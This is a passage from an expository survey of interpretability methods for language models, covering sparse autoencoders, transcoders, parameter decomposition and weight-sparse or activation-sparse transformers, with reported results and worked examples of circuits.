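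Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on two larger language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, while keeping each feature's direction close to its random starting point. These SAEs scored 0.88 for readability, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs, and did about as well at changing one fact about a city without changing others. Success at editing a model's output is therefore weaker evidence that an SAE has found a real feature than it seems.

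But "close" allowed a direction to move until its cosine similarity with its starting point was 0.8, so up to 36% of its squared length could be new. When the directions couldn't move at all, variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 for one type of SAE, and editing scores fell from about 0.73 to 0.60 for another. So learned directions do matter, though some standard tests barely detect the difference. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of those tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

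### Different runs and single neurons

If an SAE found a model's true features, training it again from a different random start should give the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared between runs. They recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

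SAEs with the simple penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs in their tests, which partly supports the one-layer results. Bricken and colleagues ran a test that was harder in one respect, comparing dictionaries from two separately trained transformers. The typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match, compared with 0.46 for neurons, though 0.72 is still well short of an exact match.

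More recent work has returned to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that, in some settings, circuits made of neurons can be as small and faithful as those made of learned features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found a possible reason in 13 transcoders for larger models, where many features closely matched single neurons. These features accounted for about half or more of all feature activity in the later layers, but little in the early ones. They also tended to recur between training runs, while most other features varied.

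Neurons are still not easy to read. Their strongest activations were about as interpretable as those of transcoder features, but their weaker ones were less interpretable. The same pattern makes Eldan and Li's examples hard to generalise from. In one model, a matching feature was typically active only about a third as often as its neuron. Neurons also rarely isolated specific word pairs. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the best transcoder feature and the best neuron for each of 1,500 pairs. The transcoder feature activated most strongly on the right pair 75.6% of the time, while the neuron almost never did.

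The models in that study had 1 billion parameters or more and used a different kind of feed-forward layer from GPT-2's. In Nanda's one-layer model, only 4% of SAE features matched a single neuron, so the case for learned features may be stronger in small models than in the later layers of large ones.

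## Splitting the weights into parts

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders describe a model's activations, which are the results of its computation, rather than the weights that perform it. A transcoder is a separate network, so it can match a layer's output without working the way the layer does. Its features also aren't part of the model, which makes it hard to turn findings about them into edits to the weights. For these reasons, some researchers split the weights themselves into parts, an approach called parameter decomposition.

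In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) reason that a model's parameters are the natural place to look for its mechanisms, because training stores whatever the model learns there. Their example is a model that has learned that the sky is blue. This fact may involve many neurons in several layers, but they argue that it corresponds to a single direction in parameter space. Removing that direction should change the output only when the model needs the fact. A neuron-by-neuron description of the model would also be perfectly accurate, but it would be very long, and many of the neurons would be polysemantic.

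### One matrix, many possible splits

The simplest part of a weight matrix is a rank-one matrix, the product of two vectors. Any matrix W is a sum of such subcomponents:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Given an input x, each subcomponent calculates v · x and adds that multiple of u to the output, so v determines what the subcomponent reads and u determines what it writes.

The same matrix can be written as such a sum in many ways. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, can be split along the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), or along (1, 1) and (1, −1) with a factor of ½ on each part.

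| Input | First split: outputs of the two subcomponents | Second split: outputs of the two subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) and (0, 0) | (½, ½) and (½, −½) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 1) and (0, 0) |

If the model's inputs always look like (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first split needs only one subcomponent at a time and the second needs both. If they look like (1, 1) or (1, −1), the second split needs only one and the first needs both. Researchers therefore have to consider the inputs as well as the weights to decide which split is better. They also allow more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, because a model in superposition can have more mechanisms than dimensions.

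### Deciding which subcomponents a token needs

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, trained a second network to estimate each subcomponent's causal importance, g, on each input. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there, and 0 means that a researcher should be able to remove it without changing the output. To test these estimates, they multiplied each subcomponent by a mask:

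m = g + (1 − g) × r

Here r can be any number from 0 to 1, so the mask can be anything from g to 1. If g is 0.6, for example, the mask can be anything from 0.6 to 1, and if g is 1, the mask is always 1. Training keeps the masked model's output close to the original's, while a penalty pushes as many importances as possible towards 0. Another term makes the subcomponents add up to the original weights.

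Unimportant subcomponents must be removable in any combination, wholly or partly. Suppose that after "The princess lost", one subcomponent adds 3 to the logit of "his" and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed all the unimportant subcomponents together would count both as unimportant. But removing only the second multiplies the odds of "his" by about 20, so both are important under the stricter rule.

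The rule also excludes decompositions that memorise the training text. Someone could invent a separate set of weights for every text, mark each set as important only on its own text, and add one last part to make the total equal the original weights. This decomposition would reproduce every output but explain nothing about the model. It fails the stricter test because the invented weights interfere with one another whenever several sets stay in place.

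### From toy models to two facts in GPT-2 small

In the first version of the method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, every component was as large as the model. For a model with 67 million parameters, 10,000 such components would require 670 billion numbers, whereas a rank-one piece of a 768 × 768 matrix requires only 1,536. Braun and colleagues estimated each component's importance from gradients, which are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component entirely. They also had to choose in advance how many components to keep active. Their method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models, but only with carefully chosen settings.

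The stochastic version uses rank-one subcomponents, learned importances and random values of r. It recovered the mechanisms of the same toy models and of two harder ones.

Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted the stochastic version to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. The existing importance networks processed each token separately, so they couldn't take context into account. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", for example, the second "bank" probably matters more for what follows. Christensen and Smith added a small attention layer so that importance could depend on the rest of the text. On a two-layer model trained to do induction, the method found the expected two-step circuit. Five of the six query, key and value matrices needed just one subcomponent each. The second layer's value matrix used 11, probably because identifying one token among 128 takes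 more than one direction.

They then decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Across the two sentences, 96 subcomponents were active. In the first feed-forward layer, two were active only on "obe" and "Bryant", and one only on "Woods". Suppressing the directions of one athlete's subcomponents in the original weights made the correct sport much less likely for that athlete and had little effect on the other. After the edit for Woods, the model still completed "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods", so the edit affected only the link from athlete to sport.

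Christensen and Smith suggest that these facts may originate in the first layer. But they also cite evidence that researchers can edit a fact at a place where the model doesn't store it, so their own edits don't establish where the facts are stored. With only two sentences, a subcomponent can also count as unimportant just because neither needs it.

### Searching for the worst combination

Random masks test typical combinations and may miss rare harmful ones. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues report that, without a search for harmful combinations, decompositions of language models could have masks that made predictions worse than random guessing. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), uses gradient ascent to find the values of r that do the most damage, and trains the subcomponents to withstand them. It also uses random masks.

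They also added a penalty on subcomponents that are important very often. Two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes add up to a single rank-one matrix, and the other penalties then do nothing to separate them.

Demanding complete robustness would be too strict. If 100 mechanisms the model isn't using each raise or lower a logit by 0.1 at random, together they typically shift it by about 1, but an adversary that removed only those with a negative effect would raise it by about 5. When evaluating a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same choices for a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find systematic faults and can't exploit the noise in one text.

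### A language model in about 10,000 subcomponents

Their main target was a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile. It has six attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 768 numbers. They decomposed all 24 attention and feed-forward matrices, but not the embeddings, starting with 38,912 subcomponents. By the end of training, 9,972 were still alive, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. On average, 205 had an importance above zero at each token position, or 2.1% of those alive.

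The table shows the loss for different ways of masking the subcomponents. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss (nats) | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones partly removed at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
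| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Using only the important subcomponents raises the loss by 0.23 nats, to 2.94. The original model had reached that loss after 12% of its training, so the reduced model lacks much of what the original learned later.

Robustness to the adversary is limited. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.84 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so the masks found in 160 steps make the predictions far worse than random guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is necessary, but expect better methods could achieve substantially more.

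The network that estimates importance has about 540 million parameters, judging from its published dimensions, or eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It also reads the whole text, including tokens that come after the one in question. The short list of 205 subcomponents therefore depends on a network that nobody has interpreted.

### Where the advantage over transcoders disappears

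Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four feed-forward layers at once. For the same number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less under three ways of counting parts. But the comparison favours VPD because they trained it to match the model's final predictions, whereas transcoders normally learn to match each layer's output.

Training the transcoders on the final predictions too removed VPD's advantage. The best transcoders raised the loss by 0.18 nats, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD. These transcoders were trained on clean inputs from the original model. When each one instead received a residual stream containing the errors of earlier transcoders, the loss rose by about 2.9 to 3.5 nats. Transcoders trained with those errors did badly on clean inputs, while VPD did about equally well in both cases. The results suggest that transcoders trained on the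 final predictions learn to compensate for one another's errors and don't reproduce each layer separately. VPD's stability is less surprising, since its training exposes it to many different combinations of masked matrices.

VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. Increasing its capacity eightfold left the number of active subcomponents between about 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of active transcoder features grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. But the subcomponents themselves varied between runs. When the researchers repeated the decomposition from different random starts, the average cosine similarity between each subcomponent's write vector and its closest match in another run was 0.48, compared with 0.81 for ordinary transcoders. They suggest that a model may have many equally good decompositions, in which case none would be the definitive list of its mechanisms.

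### Attention jobs that span several heads

Most work on attention treats the head as the unit of explanation. VPD instead splits the query and key matrices across all the heads in a layer, so one subcomponent can affect several heads. In each head, the attention score between positions i and j, before scaling, is a sum over pairs of query subcomponents c and key subcomponents d:

score(i, j) = Σ (v_c · xᵢ) × (u_c · R u_d) × (v_d · xⱼ)

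The first and last factors depend on the text at the two positions. The middle factor uses that head's part of each write vector, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the positions. A pair can therefore favour nearby tokens in one head and distant tokens in another.

In the model's second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both important on more than 96% of tokens, produce attention to recent tokens in several heads. Researchers would usually call one of these the previous-token head, because it puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had it, while removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect. The heads seem to copy largely different information from those tokens, although the evidence for this is weak.

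The same query subcomponent also works with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Some heads attend only a few tokens back, and one attends much further. Another pair links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it". This pair isn't very precise, and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

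### Six subcomponents for "her", or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Many of the subcomponents active on this prompt have nothing to do with that prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore kept the subcomponents fixed and looked for new importances that preserved only the probability of "her".

They did this with two searches. The first tested the prediction only with the unimportant subcomponents removed, and found a circuit of six. Four of them form a path from "princess", in which the first feed-forward layer detects something associated with women and the last attention layer carries that information to "lost". The other two, in the third feed-forward layer, respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The second search also required the prediction to hold under random and adversarial masks. It found 150 subcomponents, and its two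 strongest paths were almost the same as the two in the small circuit.

| Circuit | Probability of "her", rest removed | Rest partly removed at random | Rest partly removed by an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents look like an excellent explanation if judged by the first column alone. They give the right answer with more confidence than the full model, and still predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". At least one of them also helps cause the full model's prediction, since removing the last subcomponent on the path from "princess" changes the full model's top prediction to "his".

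The last column shows how much this explanation leaves out. The model also contains mechanisms that favour other words, and further mechanisms that suppress those. Removing both kinds leaves little that favours other words, which would also explain why the small circuit gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does. An adversary can remove the suppressing mechanisms and keep the ones that favour other words. The six subcomponents are enough to predict "her" on their own, but they don't explain how the full model reaches that prediction.

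The adversary chose its masks for a single prompt, which makes it easier to exploit noise. Bushnaq and colleagues reduced this problem by letting the adversary control only subcomponents that were already important somewhere in the prompt. The larger circuit did much better under the same kind of test, but its 0.443 is still below the model's 0.586, so even 150 subcomponents don't give a complete account.

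Small circuits can be misleading. For the similar prompt "The prince lost", a search without an adversary again found six subcomponents, which predict "his". These six also predict "his" when run on the princess prompt, so the model may treat "his" as the default unless something indicates a woman. The second circuit therefore seems closer to a general rule, even though the two small circuits look like separate rules for women and men. The larger circuits for the two prompts shared 95 subcomponents at the same positions.

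Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same weakness in most circuits that researchers have found by removing everything else in one fixed way, which would include the circuits for names and docstrings. But they did not test those circuits, and a whole attention head is a much larger unit than a rank-one subcomponent.

### Closing an angle bracket

For the prompt "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547 and ")" a probability of 0.079. The circuit found with an adversary has 158 subcomponents. Several of them, in the third layer's attention output, carry information about the opening bracket to the position of "v". Ablating them in the full model gives these results:

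| Model | ">" | ")" | "]" | Logit difference, ">" minus ")" | Logit difference, ")" minus "]" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.547 | 0.079 | 0.015 | 1.94 | 1.66 |
| After ablation | 0.020 | 0.279 | 0.075 | −2.64 | 1.31 |

The first logit difference falls by 4.57, from ln(0.547 / 0.079) before the ablation to ln(0.020 / 0.279) after it, so the odds of ">" over ")" are about 97 times lower. The preference for ")" over "]" hardly changes, and both become more likely. The model therefore still predicts a closing bracket but has lost much of the information about which kind.

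Subcomponents of the second layer's attention also help the third layer look for the opening bracket. Ablating this attention's outputs at "v" lowers the probability of ">" in the full model from 0.547 to 0.015. In the 158-subcomponent circuit, the same ablation leaves the probability at about 1 when everything unimportant is removed, but lowers it to 0.021 with adversarial masks. A researcher who ran the circuit alone would have wrongly concluded that this attention was unnecessary.

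### Editing one subcomponent by hand

If a subcomponent's role is clear, a researcher should be able to change it directly. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make every emoticon a surprised face, such as ":o". The edit had to leave ordinary colons alone, so changing what the model predicts after every colon wouldn't work. They found a subcomponent in the third feed-forward layer that is active mainly on the first character of an emoticon, and replaced its write vector:

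W_new = W + (u_new − u) vᵀ

The new vector points opposite to the direction that the model uses to predict "o". Because v · x is negative on emoticons, the two negatives cancel and the logit of "o" rises.

The edit worked, with some side effects. For comparison, the researchers trained small low-rank additions to the same matrix, a standard method called LoRA. With 947 examples, LoRA balanced predicting "o" and leaving other predictions alone better than the edit did. With only ten, LoRA did better than the edit on nearby tokens but worse on the rest of the dataset. The researchers had also used the subcomponent to find LoRA's training examples, choosing places in the text where it was important. They describe the task as cherry-picked, because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents used only for emoticons. The experiment shows that a readable edit is possible, but it does not show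 that most behaviours have such a convenient place to edit.

### Sparse factors without an importance network

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training an importance network. They approximate a matrix as the product of two matrices that contain mostly zeros or at least many fewer connections than a dense factorisation:

minimise the average of ‖hW − hAB‖², with at most K nonzero entries in A and B together

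Here h is an activation vector from ordinary text, written as a row. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a rank-one unit that reads from a limited set of inputs and writes to a limited set of outputs. The units are the same for every token. To find a circuit, the researchers score the units on a particular task, keep the highest-scoring ones and hold the others at their average activation.

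For one feed-forward matrix in GPT-2 small, this approximation came close to the original model's loss after a few thousand tokens, while the trained alternatives needed about a million. On four tasks, including choosing between two names and choosing a later year, its circuits needed fewer connections than those from transcoders or a modified version of VPD. The original VPD didn't match the model closely enough on this matrix for a fair comparison.

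Comparing methods by their number of connections favours a method designed to remove connections. A dense rank-one piece of this matrix has 3,840 connections, one for each of its 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs. Yan and colleagues also tried two exact factorisations with dense factors, and both needed more connections for the same performance, so the benefit comes from the sparse connections and not just from splitting the matrix.

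Errors accumulate as the method replaces more of the model. Replacing all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 small gave a loss of 3.90. Training the remaining nonzero values on another 16 million tokens lowered the loss to 3.44. This training makes the replacement more useful, but its units no longer come only from GPT-2's original weights.

Some units have recognisable roles. Four of six high-scoring units for the later-year task were most active on numbers, quantities or measurements in unrelated text. Yan and colleagues caution that other settings could produce different units and that their circuits aren't unique. They tested the circuits by fixing the unused units at their averages, and repeated the GPT-2 comparison with those units set to zero. They didn't search for the most harmful combination in either test, so these circuits could have the same weakness as the six subcomponents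 for "her".

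## Training small models to be readable

Researchers use sparse autoencoders, transcoders and parameter decomposition to find readable parts in a trained model. They can also train the model differently, so that its own neurons and weights are easier to read. They then don't need a second network to stand in for the model, but a readable model usually predicts less well than an ordinary one of the same size, or takes more compute to train.

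### Softmax linear units

One early attempt changed only the nonlinear function in the feed-forward layers. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced it with SoLU, which four of Nanda's toy language models also use:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax covers all the neurons in a layer, so the most active neurons suppress the others. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A single active neuron, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), keeps nearly its full value, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature therefore has more effect if it uses one neuron than if it is spread over four.

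In blinded tests, people could quickly find a clear explanation for 60% of SoLU neurons, compared with 35% of ordinary ones, though the gain was smaller in the largest models. At first, SoLU models predicted only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding a layer normalisation after SoLU restored performance, but Elhage and colleagues suspect that it did so partly by allowing superposition again. Normalisation enlarges small activations, so a feature spread thinly over many neurons can still affect the output. SoLU may therefore make some features easier to find and others harder.

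### Keeping one weight in a thousand

A stricter approach limits the connections between neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which almost every weight is exactly zero. After each training step, they kept the entries with the largest magnitude in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the share they kept over the first half of training. Weights set to zero still received updates, and could become nonzero again if an update made them large enough. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

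With so few connections, a neuron can't read a concept that is spread over hundreds of residual stream dimensions, or channels. Training therefore favors storing each concept in one channel or a few. Gao and colleagues also set all but the largest quarter of the activations to zero. They kept a bigram table dense, which adds a score for each possible next token to the final logits, so the sparse weights don't have to store token pairs.

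The training text was Python code written by two OpenAI models. The researchers made part of it especially simple and repetitive, an idea borrowed from TinyStories. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one, the model must close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must follow a variable's name with `.add` if the variable holds a set and `+=` if it holds a string.

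For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit with an average loss of 0.15 nats, or a probability of about 0.86 for the right token. The circuits were made of parts much smaller than heads or layers. Each part was a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. A learned mask switched each part on or off for the whole task, and parts that were off were held at their average value over the training text.

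The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on its training data. Removing only a circuit's parts from the full model badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening it without adding nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

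### A circuit that closes quotation marks

After `print('hello` in a program, the next token should be `')`, because the string opened with `('`. If the string opened with `("` instead, the next token should be `")`. The tokenizer treats each of these character pairs as one token.

In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is active on both `("` and `('`, so it detects an opening quotation mark. Another is positive on `("` and negative on `('`, so it distinguishes double quotes from single quotes. The first neuron determines where a later attention head attends, and the second determines what it copies.

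Suppose the opening token has an attention score of 5 and 19 other tokens have scores of 0. The opening token then gets 89% of the attention. If the second neuron's value is +1 for a double quotation mark and −1 for a single one, the head's output is +0.89 or −0.89. A positive output raises the logit of `")`, and a negative one raises the logit of `')`.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including those 9. In a dense model of the usual width in these experiments, a single neuron would read from all 2,048 channels. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find this circuit by following the connections, without a task to guide the search.

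The researchers also tested part of the explanation on ordinary code. The head's query seemed the same at every position, so they fixed it at a constant value. This raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, while removing the head's output raised it by 0.000147, so the simplified head kept about 82% of the original head's benefit. Only some of the circuit's nodes had a single meaning throughout the training text.

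### Counting brackets by averaging

A second task is to choose how many square brackets should close a list. A flat list needs one, while the last row of a nested list needs two. The model makes this choice without keeping an exact count:

1. Three channels detect opening brackets.
2. A head in layer 2 attends equally to every token so far, so its output is the average of the detector's values. The model uses this average as a measure of nesting depth.
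3. A head in layer 4 normally gives its attention to a "sink", an option that adds nothing to the output. If the average is high enough, its attention moves to real tokens and it raises the logit of the double closing bracket.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The detector's value is 1 on an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the second head becomes active when the average exceeds 0.15.

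| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens so far | Average | Closing brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | two (wrong) |

If this account is right, long lists should dilute the average and stray brackets should inflate it. Gao and colleagues found both kinds of error in the full, unpruned model. On long lists, the errors closely followed the shrinking value of the depth channel. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

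This is stronger evidence than a small circuit alone, because the circuit led to predictions about text that wasn't used to fit it. The failure in dense models suggests that they average too, but doesn't prove it, since other methods that spread attention over the text could also get worse as lists grow.

The three-step account leaves out parts of the model. The six channels it covers have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the researchers omitted another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. They also removed a later layer that seemed only to amplify the depth signal, and rescaled the signal to compensate. They doubt that anyone could have traced this circuit without knowing the task.

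The circuit for `.add` and `+=` resembles an induction circuit. Suppose the program contains `current = set()`. One head copies the name "current" to the position of `set()`. When "current" appears again, a later head attends to `set()` because the names match, and copies its type. The researchers only partly understand this circuit.

### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the comparison with models trained on SimpleStories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one for choosing "he" or "she" to match a name and for a simplified version of the two-name task. For a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits.

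Drori then tested whether pruning could find a circuit for a nonsense task that the model doesn't perform, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05 nats. The ordinary version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. Pruning can therefore produce a small circuit with a low loss even when the model doesn't do the task.

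Circuits for real behaviours had related faults. In the full model, one head attended strongly to the name just before the model predicted a pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token, but it still worked because only the value channels that respond to names were left. One node also separated questions from statements in a pruned circuit but not in the full model.

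For the two-name task, Drori pruned using only prompts with one male and one female name, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the answer is "him". On these prompts, choosing the pronoun that matches the first name's gender gives the same answer as choosing the one that doesn't match the second name's. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. But many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss produced circuits that used the second rule and were almost always wrong on same-gender prompts.

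Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. Most of these circuits came from setting unused nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages, as Gao and colleagues did. With averages, the pronoun circuit would have had about 100 nodes. Pruned circuits can also benefit artificially from the final layer normalisation, because removing most nodes shortens the final vector and normalisation then enlarges what is left. Preventing this made the circuits much larger but didn't reliably make them generalise better.

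These results weaken the 16-fold figure as evidence about how the models work, because the figure comes from comparing the smallest circuits that pruning can find. They weaken the account of bracket counting less, because it correctly predicted the full model's errors. A comment on Drori's post recommends removing random or adversarially chosen sets of nodes instead, as Bushnaq and colleagues do with weight subcomponents. Gao and colleagues had found that replacing unused nodes with random values from real text was a much harder test than replacing them with averages.

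### Describing one weight at a time

Circuits explain how a model does chosen tasks, but sparse models have few enough nonzero weights that researchers can study each one across ordinary text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried to describe when single feed-forward weights matter. They set a weight to zero and measured the KL divergence between the old and new predictions at every token. They then gave the most affected passages to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote 100 candidate descriptions, each a short Python function that marks certain tokens, such as "import" and "from".

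To score a description, they kept the weight only at the marked tokens, then only at the unmarked ones, and measured the loss each time. Suppose that removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010 nats. If keeping it only at the marked tokens leaves an increase of 0.0001, the description recovers 90% of the weight's effect. If keeping it only at the unmarked tokens leaves an increase of 0.0008, those tokens account for 20%. The score is the lower of 0.90 and 1 − 0.20, or 0.80.

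A weight passed if its best description scored at least 0.75 and marked no more than half of all tokens. Without the limit on marked tokens, a description that marked nearly everything could appear to recover the whole effect. Marking half the tokens at random would score about 0.5.

The researchers repeated the scoring on text that the language model had not seen. The strictest measure, the robust rate, counts only weights whose average score over ten new samples passed reliably. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed.

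| Model | Same text | One new sample | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The paper's abstract also gives a range of 12–31% for the interpretable share of sparse models' weights, without naming the measure. Another range, 20–30%, covers only weights with a large effect on the loss, and the dense models have few of these. Part of the gap may therefore arise because a single weight in a dense model does too little to describe.

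Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the absolute rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The descriptions can refer only to nearby tokens, so a weight that responds to the subject of a sentence would fail even if its role were simple. They also explain when a weight matters but not what it computes.

Weights can reveal details that a neuron's activations don't show. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers, and some of its nine input weights respond separately to numbers with one, two or three digits. In the sparse story model, a neuron seems to detect verbs of speaking, such as "whispered". Six of its 20 strongest input weights raise its activation on such verbs. Others lower it on verbs of thinking, such as "believed", or respond to punctuation.

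Another weight helps close strings. The best description based only on the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. A description that could also use the eight preceding tokens scored 0.83.

### Eight active neurons per layer

Researchers can also leave the weights dense and limit how many neurons are active. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, October 2026) does this in a five-layer model trained on TinyStories. Each feed-forward layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active at each token affect the output. Training under this limit favours specialised neurons, as in a TopK sparse autoencoder, but here the neurons are part of the language model itself.

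The readability test used GPT-4o-mini to describe what activated each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, then to pick out new examples that activated the neuron, based on that description. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer, eight active | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Dense model with the same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense model with the same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |

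Width explains little of the difference, since the dense model with as many neurons scored 0.667. The researchers also inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific meaning for each. One activates on the moral of a story, in phrases like "learned a lesson", and another activates on mentions of loud noises.

After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. When all but eleven neurons are set to zero, the model still reproduces over 95% of that probability. Some of the eleven respond to words such as "for" and "something", one responds to hunger, and later ones promote "eat". Strongly reversing the hunger neuron's activation makes "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

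Across 16 prompts, a median of 12 neurons reproduced at least 95% of the right word's probability, and only one prompt needed more than 50. The next word had a probability above 0.8 in all 16 prompts, so less predictable words may need more neurons. Small circuits also missed some backup routes. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but removing them left "mirror" with 90% of its probability. The circuits contain only feed-forward neurons, so they don't explain the attention heads. They also rely on setting everything else to zero, which produced misleading circuits in Drori's tests.

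*Self-Ablating Transformers* applies a similar limit only during training. Gates added to each layer select the few neurons and attention units most relevant to the text. The model learns to predict both with and without this limit, and the researchers then remove the gates, leaving an ordinary transformer. In a small TinyStories model, an automatically found circuit for the two-name task shrank from 79 connections to 30 in the best versions. The average score for neuron descriptions rose only from 0.41 to 0.46 in the one version tested.

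All the self-ablating versions had losses about 0.12 to 0.20 nats higher than the ordinary model's. This could explain some of the reduction in circuit size, since a weaker model may have fewer mechanisms to find. The total size of the weights also rose, which the researchers take as a sign that specialised parts can matter more for readability than overall sparsity.

### An answer key for other methods

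Researchers can use the Sparse Transformer to test dictionary methods on text, much as they used the known board state in Othello. Each feed-forward layer's output is exactly the sum of eight known vectors, one for each active neuron, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. A good dictionary method should recover those vectors.

Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on the third layer, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number of active ones. They then matched each neuron to the learned feature with the most similar output vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. The autoencoder did worse even though it receives the layer's output directly, while the transcoder has to predict that output from the input.

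The transcoder had the advantage of sharing the layer's design, but it also did better when the number of active features, or the rule for choosing them, was changed for both methods. This is good evidence that learning what a layer does recovers its parts better than compressing its output. However, a similarity of 0.709 is far from an exact match. The test also uses the neurons as the right answer, although some of them are hard to describe.

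The researchers also used the model to study superposition. They trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer, which had 8,192. Each sparse neuron was associated mainly with about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron combined the roles of about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron, for example, helped predict body parts after "own", verbs after "they" and expressions of time after "upon". Polysemantic neurons can therefore arise when a layer compresses many specialised features, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. The experiment doesn't show that polysemantic neurons in ordinary models arise this way, because the compressed features came from a sparse layer.

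### The price of readable weights

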